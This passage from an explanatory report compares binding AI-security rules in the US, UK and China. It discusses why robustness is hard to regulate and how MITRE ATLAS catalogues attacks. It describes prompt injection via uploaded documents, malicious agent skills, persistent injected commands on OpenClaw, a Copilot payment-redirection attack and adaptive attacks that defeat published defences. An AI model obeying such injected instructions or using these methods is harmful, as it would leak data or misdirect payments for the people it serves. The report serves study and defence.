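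Government bodies do not use the terms consistently. Giella found both on the websites of the State and Energy Departments, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has published guidance on corporate compliance. CISA was not on the task force in November. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators.

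### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased model weights, the main part of a model's parameters, against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, but the developer must follow its own framework,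 and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The duty does not cover weights that the developer has already released, and it does not address prompt injection or copying a model through queries. The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft under that heading if the thieves had not yet harmed anyone with the model. The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger.

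New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

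The Trump administration wants a single national policy in place of such state laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order from December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that the department had joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A bipartisan draft bill published that month would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

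None of this suspends SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, a draft bill has no legal force, and the Colorado case concerns discrimination. Companies may still have less reason to invest in complying with a law that Congress might soon override.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) that the commission had demanded documents from both companies in an inquiry it began in the summer. The FTC reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

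The commission can use this power against poor security in two ways. It can accuse a company of deception if the company promises customers protection that it does not provide, for example by advertising an assistant as immune to hidden instructions. It can also accuse a company of unfairness for weak security, even if the company made no promise. The commission must then show that the weak security causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit outweighs it. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that the commission may treat careless data security as unfair.

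Consumer law is therefore the broadest binding rule on AI security in the United States, since it applies to models of any size and to any kind of attack. It is also vague. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required the medical laboratory LabMD to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what LabMD had to do. The same problem would arise with attacks on models, because even specialists disagree about what protection is adequate. The FTC also usually acts only after something has gone wrong, and opening an inquiry does not mean it has found that anyone broke the law.

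The FTC has no authority over banks. If the bank with the loan scorer and the customer assistant were American, the federal banking agencies would regulate it. They require banks to protect customer information and to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. These rules apply to both systems but do not mention attacks on models.

### The United Kingdom

The British government has addressed AI-specific attacks directly, but only through a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and later formed the basis of a European specification.

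Binding duties come from general legislation. The UK General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to protect personal data with appropriate measures and to report most breaches within 72 hours. Guidance from the British data protection authority explains how an attacker can infer training data from a model's outputs, so a bank would struggle to argue that its duty covers only the database. The regulation is much less useful against evasion, because an applicant who rearranges debts to fool the bank's loan-scoring model has not obtained anyone's data.

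The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, to manage the risks to their systems. They also cover larger cloud providers, which may include a company that sells access to a model online. Financial supervisors oversee banks instead.

As introduced in November 2025, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill extends these regulations to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It requires organisations to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Many of the details depend on later regulations.

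The bill could make the supply chain behind an AI system safer, because models run in data centres and many companies leave their IT to outside firms. But it does not explicitly require anyone to protect a model against poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. A regulator could interpret the general requirement to manage risks as including this protection, and the voluntary code would help it decide what to expect.

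A separate British AI law does not appear to be close. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, with disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants such principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. International principles could spare companies from following different rules in each country, but they take time to negotiate and bind nobody until a country writes them into law.

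### China

China's Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", a term that covers almost any organisation that runs a computer network or online service. These operators must guard against intrusions, keep logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for failing to protect a network to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

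The amendments also put AI into the law for the first time. The new Article 20 requires the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen the monitoring of risks. It gives companies no specific duty to defend their models, so an AI provider's security duties under the law are largely those of any other network operator.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, set more detailed duties. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company uses only internally. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, prevent prohibited content and correct the model if it produces any. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

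A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, set out the tests for this assessment. A national standard with largely similar requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but in practice a provider that wants to register has to show that it meets this one.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of other people's rights. The provider checks its training data and rejects a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. It then draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

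These tests would catch few of the attacks on models described earlier. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor can use harmless-looking text, which passes a check for prohibited content. A model can also answer all 1,000 questions acceptably and still reveal a customer's account details when an uploaded letter contains instructions to do so. The tests do help against attackers who try to make a model produce banned text, since a model that refuses reliably is harder to misuse this way.

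A smaller part of the document deals with attackers. Providers must separate the computers used for training from those that run the service, audit their software for vulnerabilities and monitor for malicious inputs, including "injection attacks". The document lists that phrase alongside two familiar attacks on websites, so it probably refers to SQL injection and similar methods, although an official could read it to include prompt injection. Unlike the content tests, these measures have no numerical pass mark.

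China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee published in 2024, discusses the other attacks, including poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and model theft. But the framework is only advisory, so China's approach to attacks against the model itself is closer to the United Kingdom's than one might expect from its strict registration system.

### The duties compared

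The table leaves out the federal banking rules and shows only the most relevant duties that bind someone.

| Duty | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Federal agencies must fix software flaws by set deadlines. Large developers must follow their own published plan for securing unreleased weights (California). | Organisations must protect personal data, and essential services and larger cloud providers must manage risks to their systems. | Network operators must protect their networks. Public generative AI services must also meet the registration standard in practice. |
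| Test | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks (California). Federal review of new models is formally voluntary. | No specific duty to test models against attack. | Providers must test training data and answers, mainly for prohibited content. |
| Report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger (California); 72 hours from 2027 (New York). Both laws cover only the largest developers. | 72 hours for most personal data breaches. The 2025 bill adds a 24-hour first notice for regulated services. | Four hours for serious incidents at most network operators, and one hour for critical infrastructure. |
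| Prove compliance | Large developers must publish their framework and a report on each new frontier model (California). | Organisations must show a regulator that their measures are appropriate. | Providers must submit an assessment before a public service can register. |

Of the three countries, only China normally requires a company to satisfy an authority before launching a public generative AI service. Officials could use this check to require tests against poisoning or prompt injection if they added them to the standard. California gets its evidence from developers' own documents, which the attorney general can compare with what the developers do. British regulators usually ask for evidence when they inspect an organisation or investigate an incident.

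The reporting duties all depend on harm to people, leaked data or disruption to a service, but an attack on a model may cause none of these visibly. If a broker poisoned the loan scorer, the bank would keep making loans as usual and might notice only a rise in defaults a year later.

The countries also regulate different systems. China's measures on generative AI would apply to the customer assistant if the bank offered it to the public, but not to the loan scorer. The reverse is true under the EU's AI Act. The laws in California and New York would apply to neither system, though they could bind the company that supplies the assistant's model. A bank operating in all these places could not rely on any one country's rules for how to protect both systems.

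## Why the security of AI systems is hard to write into binding rules

Most of the laws described so far require "appropriate" or "adequate" security without specifying what an AI system must withstand. One reason is that nobody can yet measure a model's resistance to attack well enough to set a reliable pass mark. Other reasons include how models work, how companies split the work of building AI systems, how slowly legislatures move and what governments want. Some of these obstacles would remain even if the rules were written differently.

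### What "resilient" leaves undefined

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attackers. But its provisions on robustness contain no parameters, metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out. An engineer could try to supply one with a standard measure from machine learning, the worst-case loss:

worst-case loss at x = maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

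Here f is the model and x is an input, such as the figures in a loan application. The correct answer is y, and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from it. An attacker adds a change δ to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the rule allows. The formula gives the loss from the most damaging of these changes. Averaging this loss over many applications gives a score for the whole model.

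The score depends heavily on Δ. If Δ allows no changes, the formula measures ordinary error, and any accurate loan scorer does well. If Δ allows every change, any applicant can submit a perfect borrower's figures, and every scorer that ever approves a loan fails. A useful rule would set a limit between these extremes, such as letting the applicant move up to €5,000 from one type of debt to another. Someone has to choose that limit, and a limit for loan applications would not work for X-rays or road signs.

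Rules for text are harder still to write, because a change to text has no obvious size. One short sentence can do more damage than ten added pages. Since no finite set of guardrails works against every possible prompt, a law that set Δ to all text and tolerated no failures would in effect ban language models.

The damage an attacker can do also depends on what they know. An employee who has the scorer's parameters can calculate which change does the most damage, while a fraudster who sees only approvals and refusals may never find it. Testers may miss it too, so the true worst case may be worse than anything they find. They can prove that a system fails the standard by finding a successful attack, but failing to find one does not prove that the system passes.

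Finally, the rule needs a pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which should block some harmless clips rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. A stricter mark also has drawbacks. NIST (2025) warns that a model optimised to resist attacks may be less accurate and less fair, so a bank that makes its credit-scoring model harder to fool could end up refusing loans to honest applicants.

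An auditor can check a claim only if it names the system, the conditions and the acceptance criterion, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). The paper's example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy under a stated amount of noise. Passing that test is weak evidence that the classifier can handle fog or blur, and even weaker evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

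### What a clean test proves

Suppose the bank hires testers who send its customer assistant 1,000 letters with hidden instructions, and none of them works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The bank can then say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, a million such letters would produce about 3,000 successful attacks. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million failed attacks in a row.

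Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a real case in June in which an assistant withstood 6,000 injection attempts. That result is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.05%, or 500 successes in a million attempts. Willison thought training models to resist injection was making attacks much harder, but still advised against using a model where an attack could do irreversible damage.

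Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but a real attacker learns from each refusal, so the 0.3% is no longer a ceiling. An attacker who finds a letter that works can also send it to other customers.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, show how wrong it can be to assume that repeated attack attempts are independent. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 86% chance of success within ten tries and would be practically certain to succeed within 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because every attempt failed in some test scenarios while early attempts succeeded in others. A regulator who knew only the single-attempt rate could not work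 out a persistent attacker's chance of success.

Safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards. A law that set a maximum attack success rate for a model would therefore have to specify the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cautions that an attack success rate describes only one test session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. The paper suggests using several runs to establish a rough benchmark. It also recommends testing a banking chatbot with attacks that concern banking, since a low success rate on unrelated questions could be misleading.

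### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhan and others, who beat eight defences against hidden instructions more than half the time.

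*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) covers tests of four defences on two models, in which attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker could retry. On one model, Qwen, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the responses. In a public competition designed with British and American government institutes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models through hidden instructions. No model was immune, according to Dziemian (2026) of Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

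These results are strong evidence against trusting a developer's own figures, but weaker evidence that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. A defence that makes an attack take a month instead of an afternoon would still deter many fraudsters.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at extracting secrets from the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can recognise such secrets far more easily than bad financial advice, but it can also recognise and block a payment to an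 unknown account. *Beyond Pattern Matching* likewise finds that lasting defences tend to depend on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. A law could require limits of this kind without first settling how to measure the model's own resistance to attack.

### Weaknesses without a patch

Much of cybersecurity law, including the Cyber Resilience Act and the American directive on patching, assumes that someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer fixes it and customers install the fix. Prompt injection has no such fix. Poisoning is easier to undo in principle, because the bank could delete the fake repayment records and retrain its scorer, but it would have to know which records were fake. NIST warns that poisoning in a large language model can survive later safety training, and a buyer often cannot search the parameters for it as one might search open-source code.

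A rule requiring companies to remove every known weakness from their AI systems would amount to a ban, because no company could comply. A binding rule could instead require companies to manage the remaining risk, just as the law requires brakes and seat belts even though nobody can make a car that never crashes.

The history of SQL injection also suggests that the lack of a patch is only part of the problem. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. Software engineers could prevent the attack completely, but many websites stayed exposed. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

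### Responsibility split among several companies

A typical AI system involves a company that makes the model, an integrator that builds a product around it and a deployer that uses the product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this a "many-hands problem" because nobody sees all the risks or is fully responsible for them. The model maker usually has the most expertise but cannot foresee which tools others will connect to the model. The deployer often decides what those tools may do, yet has some of the lightest duties under the AI Act. Companies that make the tools mostly fall outside the Act's main categories.

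The Act tries to close the gap with duties to share information. The maker of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a maker could satisfy this duty with a few general warnings, and that downstream companies have little power to demand more. The 2026 amendments added a stronger duty. If a company repurposes another provider's AI system for a high-risk use, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk uses.

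Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and asked 128 practitioners to assess them. The practitioners' comments led to one addition, on outside components and suppliers.

Split responsibility explains the customer assistant's weak protection better than the loan scorer's. The bank collected the scorer's data, trained the model and uses it, so the bank is clearly responsible, but the law is still vague about what it must do. Legislators can also assign a duty to one party when several contribute, as product law does with manufacturers, but that party needs access to what the others know.

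### Attacks that change faster than legislation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's security duty for most high-risk systems will start in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. According to David C., the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, the year after the proposal. NIST issued versions of its taxonomy in January 2024 and March 2025, as Nextgov/FCW reported, and its November 2026 draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents.

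Types of attack change more slowly than the methods used to carry them out. Evasion and poisoning were well known before the EU AI Act was proposed in 2021, and the list of attacks in its Article 15 is not out of date. The list omits prompt injection, but the article's general wording probably covers it. The pace of change is therefore a good reason to keep particular techniques and defences out of a statute, but a weak reason to avoid a general duty. The details can go into technical standards, although the European ones are late.

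Agents are harder to write rules for because the systems change as well as the attacks. The AI Act decides whether a system is high-risk largely from its intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives, which can change long after its release. Connecting the bank's assistant to the payment system, for example, could make it far more dangerous without making it high-risk under the Act.

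### Governments that choose not to regulate

Some governments could write binding rules but prefer not to, as the American order that disclaims any compulsory licensing shows. Better measurement would not overcome this reluctance. A government that wants a numerical standard can set one even when measurement is poor. China sets pass marks for public chatbots, although the result depends on which questions the tester draws.

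A government can also pass a law and then underfund its enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in six units in late 2025, against a target of 140. They put base pay for its senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. An office that struggles to hire specialists will find it hard to challenge a company's claim that its security is "appropriate".

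### The case for binding rules

Companies already have some reason to protect their AI systems. If applicants fool a bank's loan-scoring model, the bank loses money on the loans. The reason is weaker when the loss falls on someone else. NIST observes that hidden instructions in a document often harm the person using the model, such as a customer whose contact details are changed by the bank's assistant. Past borrowers have even less protection if someone infers from a model that they fell behind on payments, since they may no longer be customers and had no say in the bank's security budget.

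Liability can make a bank take care, because it has to compensate customers it harms, but only when those customers notice the harm and can trace it. A borrower will rarely learn that someone queried a model about them. The AI Act itself gives individuals no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, although other laws may.

The other main argument is that buyers cannot judge how secure a system is. A VentureBeat comparison of four developers in spring 2026 found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four settings, some with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one setting, Meta had used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google had published no injection results. A bank choosing a supplier could not rank the four on this evidence, so a supplier gains little by spending more on security. Requiring developers to publish their test results in a common format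 might be enough to fix this, without setting a minimum level of protection.

Rules can also create demand for better methods. NIST reports that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, is so expensive that developers in avionics and cryptography use it mainly where regulations require it. But researchers cannot yet apply these proofs to the largest models at an acceptable cost, so requiring them today would effectively ban those models.

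### The case against them

The most serious objection is that a law could make immature methods compulsory. If a legislature had required one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, companies would have had to keep paying for it, and customers might have trusted it. To avoid this, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and terms, more specific standards for each field, and a repository of tests and benchmarks to which providers can add new methods. This would keep the details out of the statute, but it would also let companies propose the tests used to judge them, so an independent body would have to decide which tests count.

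Cost is another objection, particularly for small firms. Owotogbe and colleagues note that thorough testing can take a lot of computing power and time. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) counts at least 20 duties on security, safety and robustness in the AI Act, and a start-up has fewer people than a bank to handle them. Lawmakers can adjust the duties to the possible harm and assign the most expensive tests to the model maker, which can spread the cost over all its customers. Some protections also cost almost nothing. For example, a small firm can remove a serious risk by not letting its chatbot make payments. An exemption based on size alone would be harder to defend, because a customer loses the same amount whether the careless company is large or small.

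Critics also fear that companies will fill in forms instead of improving security. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking compliance with the AI Act, shows how this could happen. A provider could answer yes to "Does the system maintain cybersecurity across its full lifecycle?" without having tested anything. Other questions cover which technical measures the provider uses but set no threshold. An authority could instead require an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. An assurance case is harder to fake, but a company can still write a persuasive one around a weak test, so the authority needs staff who can recognize the weakness.

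### Would a rule about process avoid these problems?

Legislators could tell companies what they must do instead of stating what a system must withstand. The AI Act does both. Article 15 requires a result, while Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life. Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 9's approach suits agents better, because many of agents' failures appear only in use.

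Companies could comply with such a rule without a patch, by restricting tools, keeping logs and preparing for incidents. The rule would also go out of date more slowly than a list of techniques if companies had to repeat their tests when the system or the known attacks changed.

The measurement problem would shrink but not disappear. An inspector can check whether the bank tested its assistant, how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adapt their attacks, but the law would still have to say how much effort is enough. The developers of the 12 broken defences had also tested them, mostly against attacks that were too weak, so a rule that only required testing would have changed little. NIST considers testing before release worthwhile despite the theoretical limits, but advises organisations not to rely on it alone.

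A government opposed to regulation would reject a rule about process as readily as any other. Such a rule would also leave responsibility split between the company that supplies a model and the company that uses it, and that split might become a bigger problem. A bank that builds an assistant on a bought model can follow every required step and still know nothing about how the supplier trained the model. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For a process rule to work in the bank's case, the supplier would also have to be required to share its test results and let the bank run its own tests.

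## How MITRE ATLAS records attacks on AI systems

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is far more specific about attacks than the laws are. It describes more than a hundred ways of attacking an AI system, with examples of attacks that criminals or researchers have carried out.

### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

MITRE ran ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, before it turned to machine learning. ATT&CK describes how intruders behave, such as how they steal passwords or move from one computer to the next. Security teams use its terms to record what they have seen and compare it with what other teams have seen.

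In autumn 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released a similar catalogue for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Eleven other organisations took part, including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and the University of Toronto, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. The article also cites a 2020 Microsoft report in which 89% of organisations lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems.

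MITRE released a second version in 2021 under the name ATLAS, which it hoped would attract more users. Eidson dates the release to the spring, but the public website opened in June. According to MITRE (2021), ATLAS started with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE took 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK.

ATLAS shares its layout with ATT&CK, so security staff who know one catalogue can read the other. The shared layout is also useful because many attacks on a model involve ordinary steps such as opening an account or stealing a password. But the layout suits attacks that unfold in stages. A loan applicant who rearranges debts to get a better score needs only the application form and some idea of how the scorer behaves, so there are few stages to record.

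### Tactics, techniques and case studies

In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. A technique is a method of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of the method. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are controls against particular techniques. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps, each labeled with a tactic.

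Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a letter that a customer uploads to the bank's assistant. The tactic is Execution, because the fraudster wants the system to carry out an instruction. The technique is LLM Prompt Injection, and the sub-technique is Indirect, because the instruction arrives in a document that the assistant reads. If the assistant then uses one of its tools to send customer data to the fraudster, that step's tactic is Exfiltration. One mitigation for both steps is to restrict which tools an agent may use while it handles untrusted data, which resembles David C's advice to reduce the model's privileges.

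Two of the tactics exist only in ATLAS, and *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders, explains why ATT&CK has no equivalent. AI Model Access covers the level of access an attacker can gain to the model, from sending queries to holding the parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation that is useful only for attacking a model, such as crafting a misleading input, building a backdoor or training a substitute model to practise on. The fraud ring would be using this tactic when it fits its own model to the bank's loan scores.

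Every entry has a code. AML.TA0000 is the tactic AI Model Access, AML.T0014 is the technique Discover AI Model Family, and AML.CS0004 is a case study about a tax fraud in China. A sub-technique adds three digits to the code of its technique, as in AML.T0008.001. The codes are useful because the names change. In September 2025, for instance, MITRE changed the name of one technique from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

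MITRE also publishes the catalogue in a public repository, *ATLAS Data*, which puts the tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies in one structured text file that a program can read. It provides the data in STIX, a common format for exchanging information about threats, and as layers for the software that displays ATT&CK. A company can therefore load ATLAS into security tools it already has instead of copying entries by hand.

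### How large the catalogue is

Published counts of ATLAS's techniques differ, mostly because some include sub-techniques. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in version 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques. According to CyberDefenders, the May release has roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques.

The table shows how the catalogue has grown. The September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. The last two figures in the bottom row come from EC-Council, whose total of 170 matches the May release.

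| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE added 36 techniques to ATLAS in the first four years and another 35 in the eight months after September 2025. MITRE had more contributors by then, and some entries, such as Drive-by Compromise and Escape to Host, were already in ATT&CK, so the increase doesn't mean that attacks became twice as varied. MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date. CyberDefenders recommends citing the release instead of a fixed number.

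ATT&CK remains much larger than ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of version 20 covering company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. ATT&CK also describes 182 groups of attackers and the software they use. That level of detail would be hard to match for AI because so few people who attack AI systems have been caught or studied.

### Additions for AI agents

Most of the recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents. MITRE wrote the first batch, released in September 2025, with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents and counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in the batch. One of them, AI Agent Context Poisoning, means planting text in a conversation with an agent, or in the memory it keeps between conversations, to influence its later behaviour. Other additions cover changing an agent's settings, reading the passwords stored in them, and using the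 agent's own tools to send data out.

A second batch followed in early 2026. Zenity describes five techniques that it helped to shape:

- AI Service API (AML.T0096): using an AI service's programming interface to hide an attacker's activity among legitimate traffic
- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098): using an agent to find passwords and keys in connected tools, such as a shared file store
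- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099): leaving false or malicious content where an agent's tools will pick it up
- AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100): designing a web page that leads a browsing agent to click a link or copy harmful code
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101): using an agent's tools to delete files

ATLAS covers more than attacks on models. Its AI Service API technique, for example, came from the case of SesameOp, a backdoor program that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants interface. The attackers sent commands through the service because traffic to it looks normal, and they did not poison or mislead a model.

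MITRE can also react quickly to a new product. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw on 9 February, six days after the latest attack. In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet and obtained passwords and keys for connected applications. In the second, researchers hid a malicious instruction in a skill, an add-on that users share through a public registry. They exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

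The third attack took over the user's computer after a single click on a malicious link. In the fourth, the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page ran a script, which added further instructions to the agent's future prompts and let the attacker keep sending commands. MITRE added seven techniques as a result of the investigation. For three of the techniques in the report, including Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration, MITRE had no mitigation and wrote "Still Under Investigation".

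Much of this work came out of Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with member companies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen companies contributed to the phase that ended with the April 2026 updates. Five are banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds.

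The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK has become less clear. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, has its own AI techniques. They include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site. A security team may now find the same attack in both catalogues under different codes.

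### How an attack gets into the catalogue

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study to the ATLAS team. For example, Zenity Labs described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and MITRE and Zenity used the details to write several new techniques. In the attack, an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and text injected by the attacker makes it reply with the attacker's account number and cite a genuine-looking file. The employee then pays the attacker.

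Cunningham and Dotter describe new procedures for submitting material and a faster one for major incidents, but not what evidence a submission needs or who decides on it. In general terms, MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. In September 2025 MITRE added a rating to each technique, called maturity, which shows how strong the evidence for it is:

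- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

ATLAS labels a case study an "incident" if a real adversary carried out the attack and an "exercise" if researchers or testers did. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* classifies HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw as an exercise. The page is on PromptRiskDB, an independent website that republishes ATLAS data.

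The labels matter because the descriptions can be misleading without them. MITRE's report on OpenClaw refers to "critical incidents", although researchers carried out all four attacks. Another example is a case study from iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's red team used face-swapping software to pass a mobile identity check under a false name in a test environment. PromptRiskDB lists the last step of the record as Financial Harm, but nobody lost any money, and the text describes the harm only as something the researchers "could then have caused".

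Zenity and iProov both sell protection against the attacks they submitted, so they benefit when ATLAS presents those attacks as important. The attacks are still real, and such companies look for weaknesses full time and often find them before criminals do. But the number of entries on a subject partly depends on which companies chose to contribute, so it is poor evidence of how common the attacks are. MITRE also doesn't endorse a supplier's product by accepting its account of an attack.

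### Confidential reports

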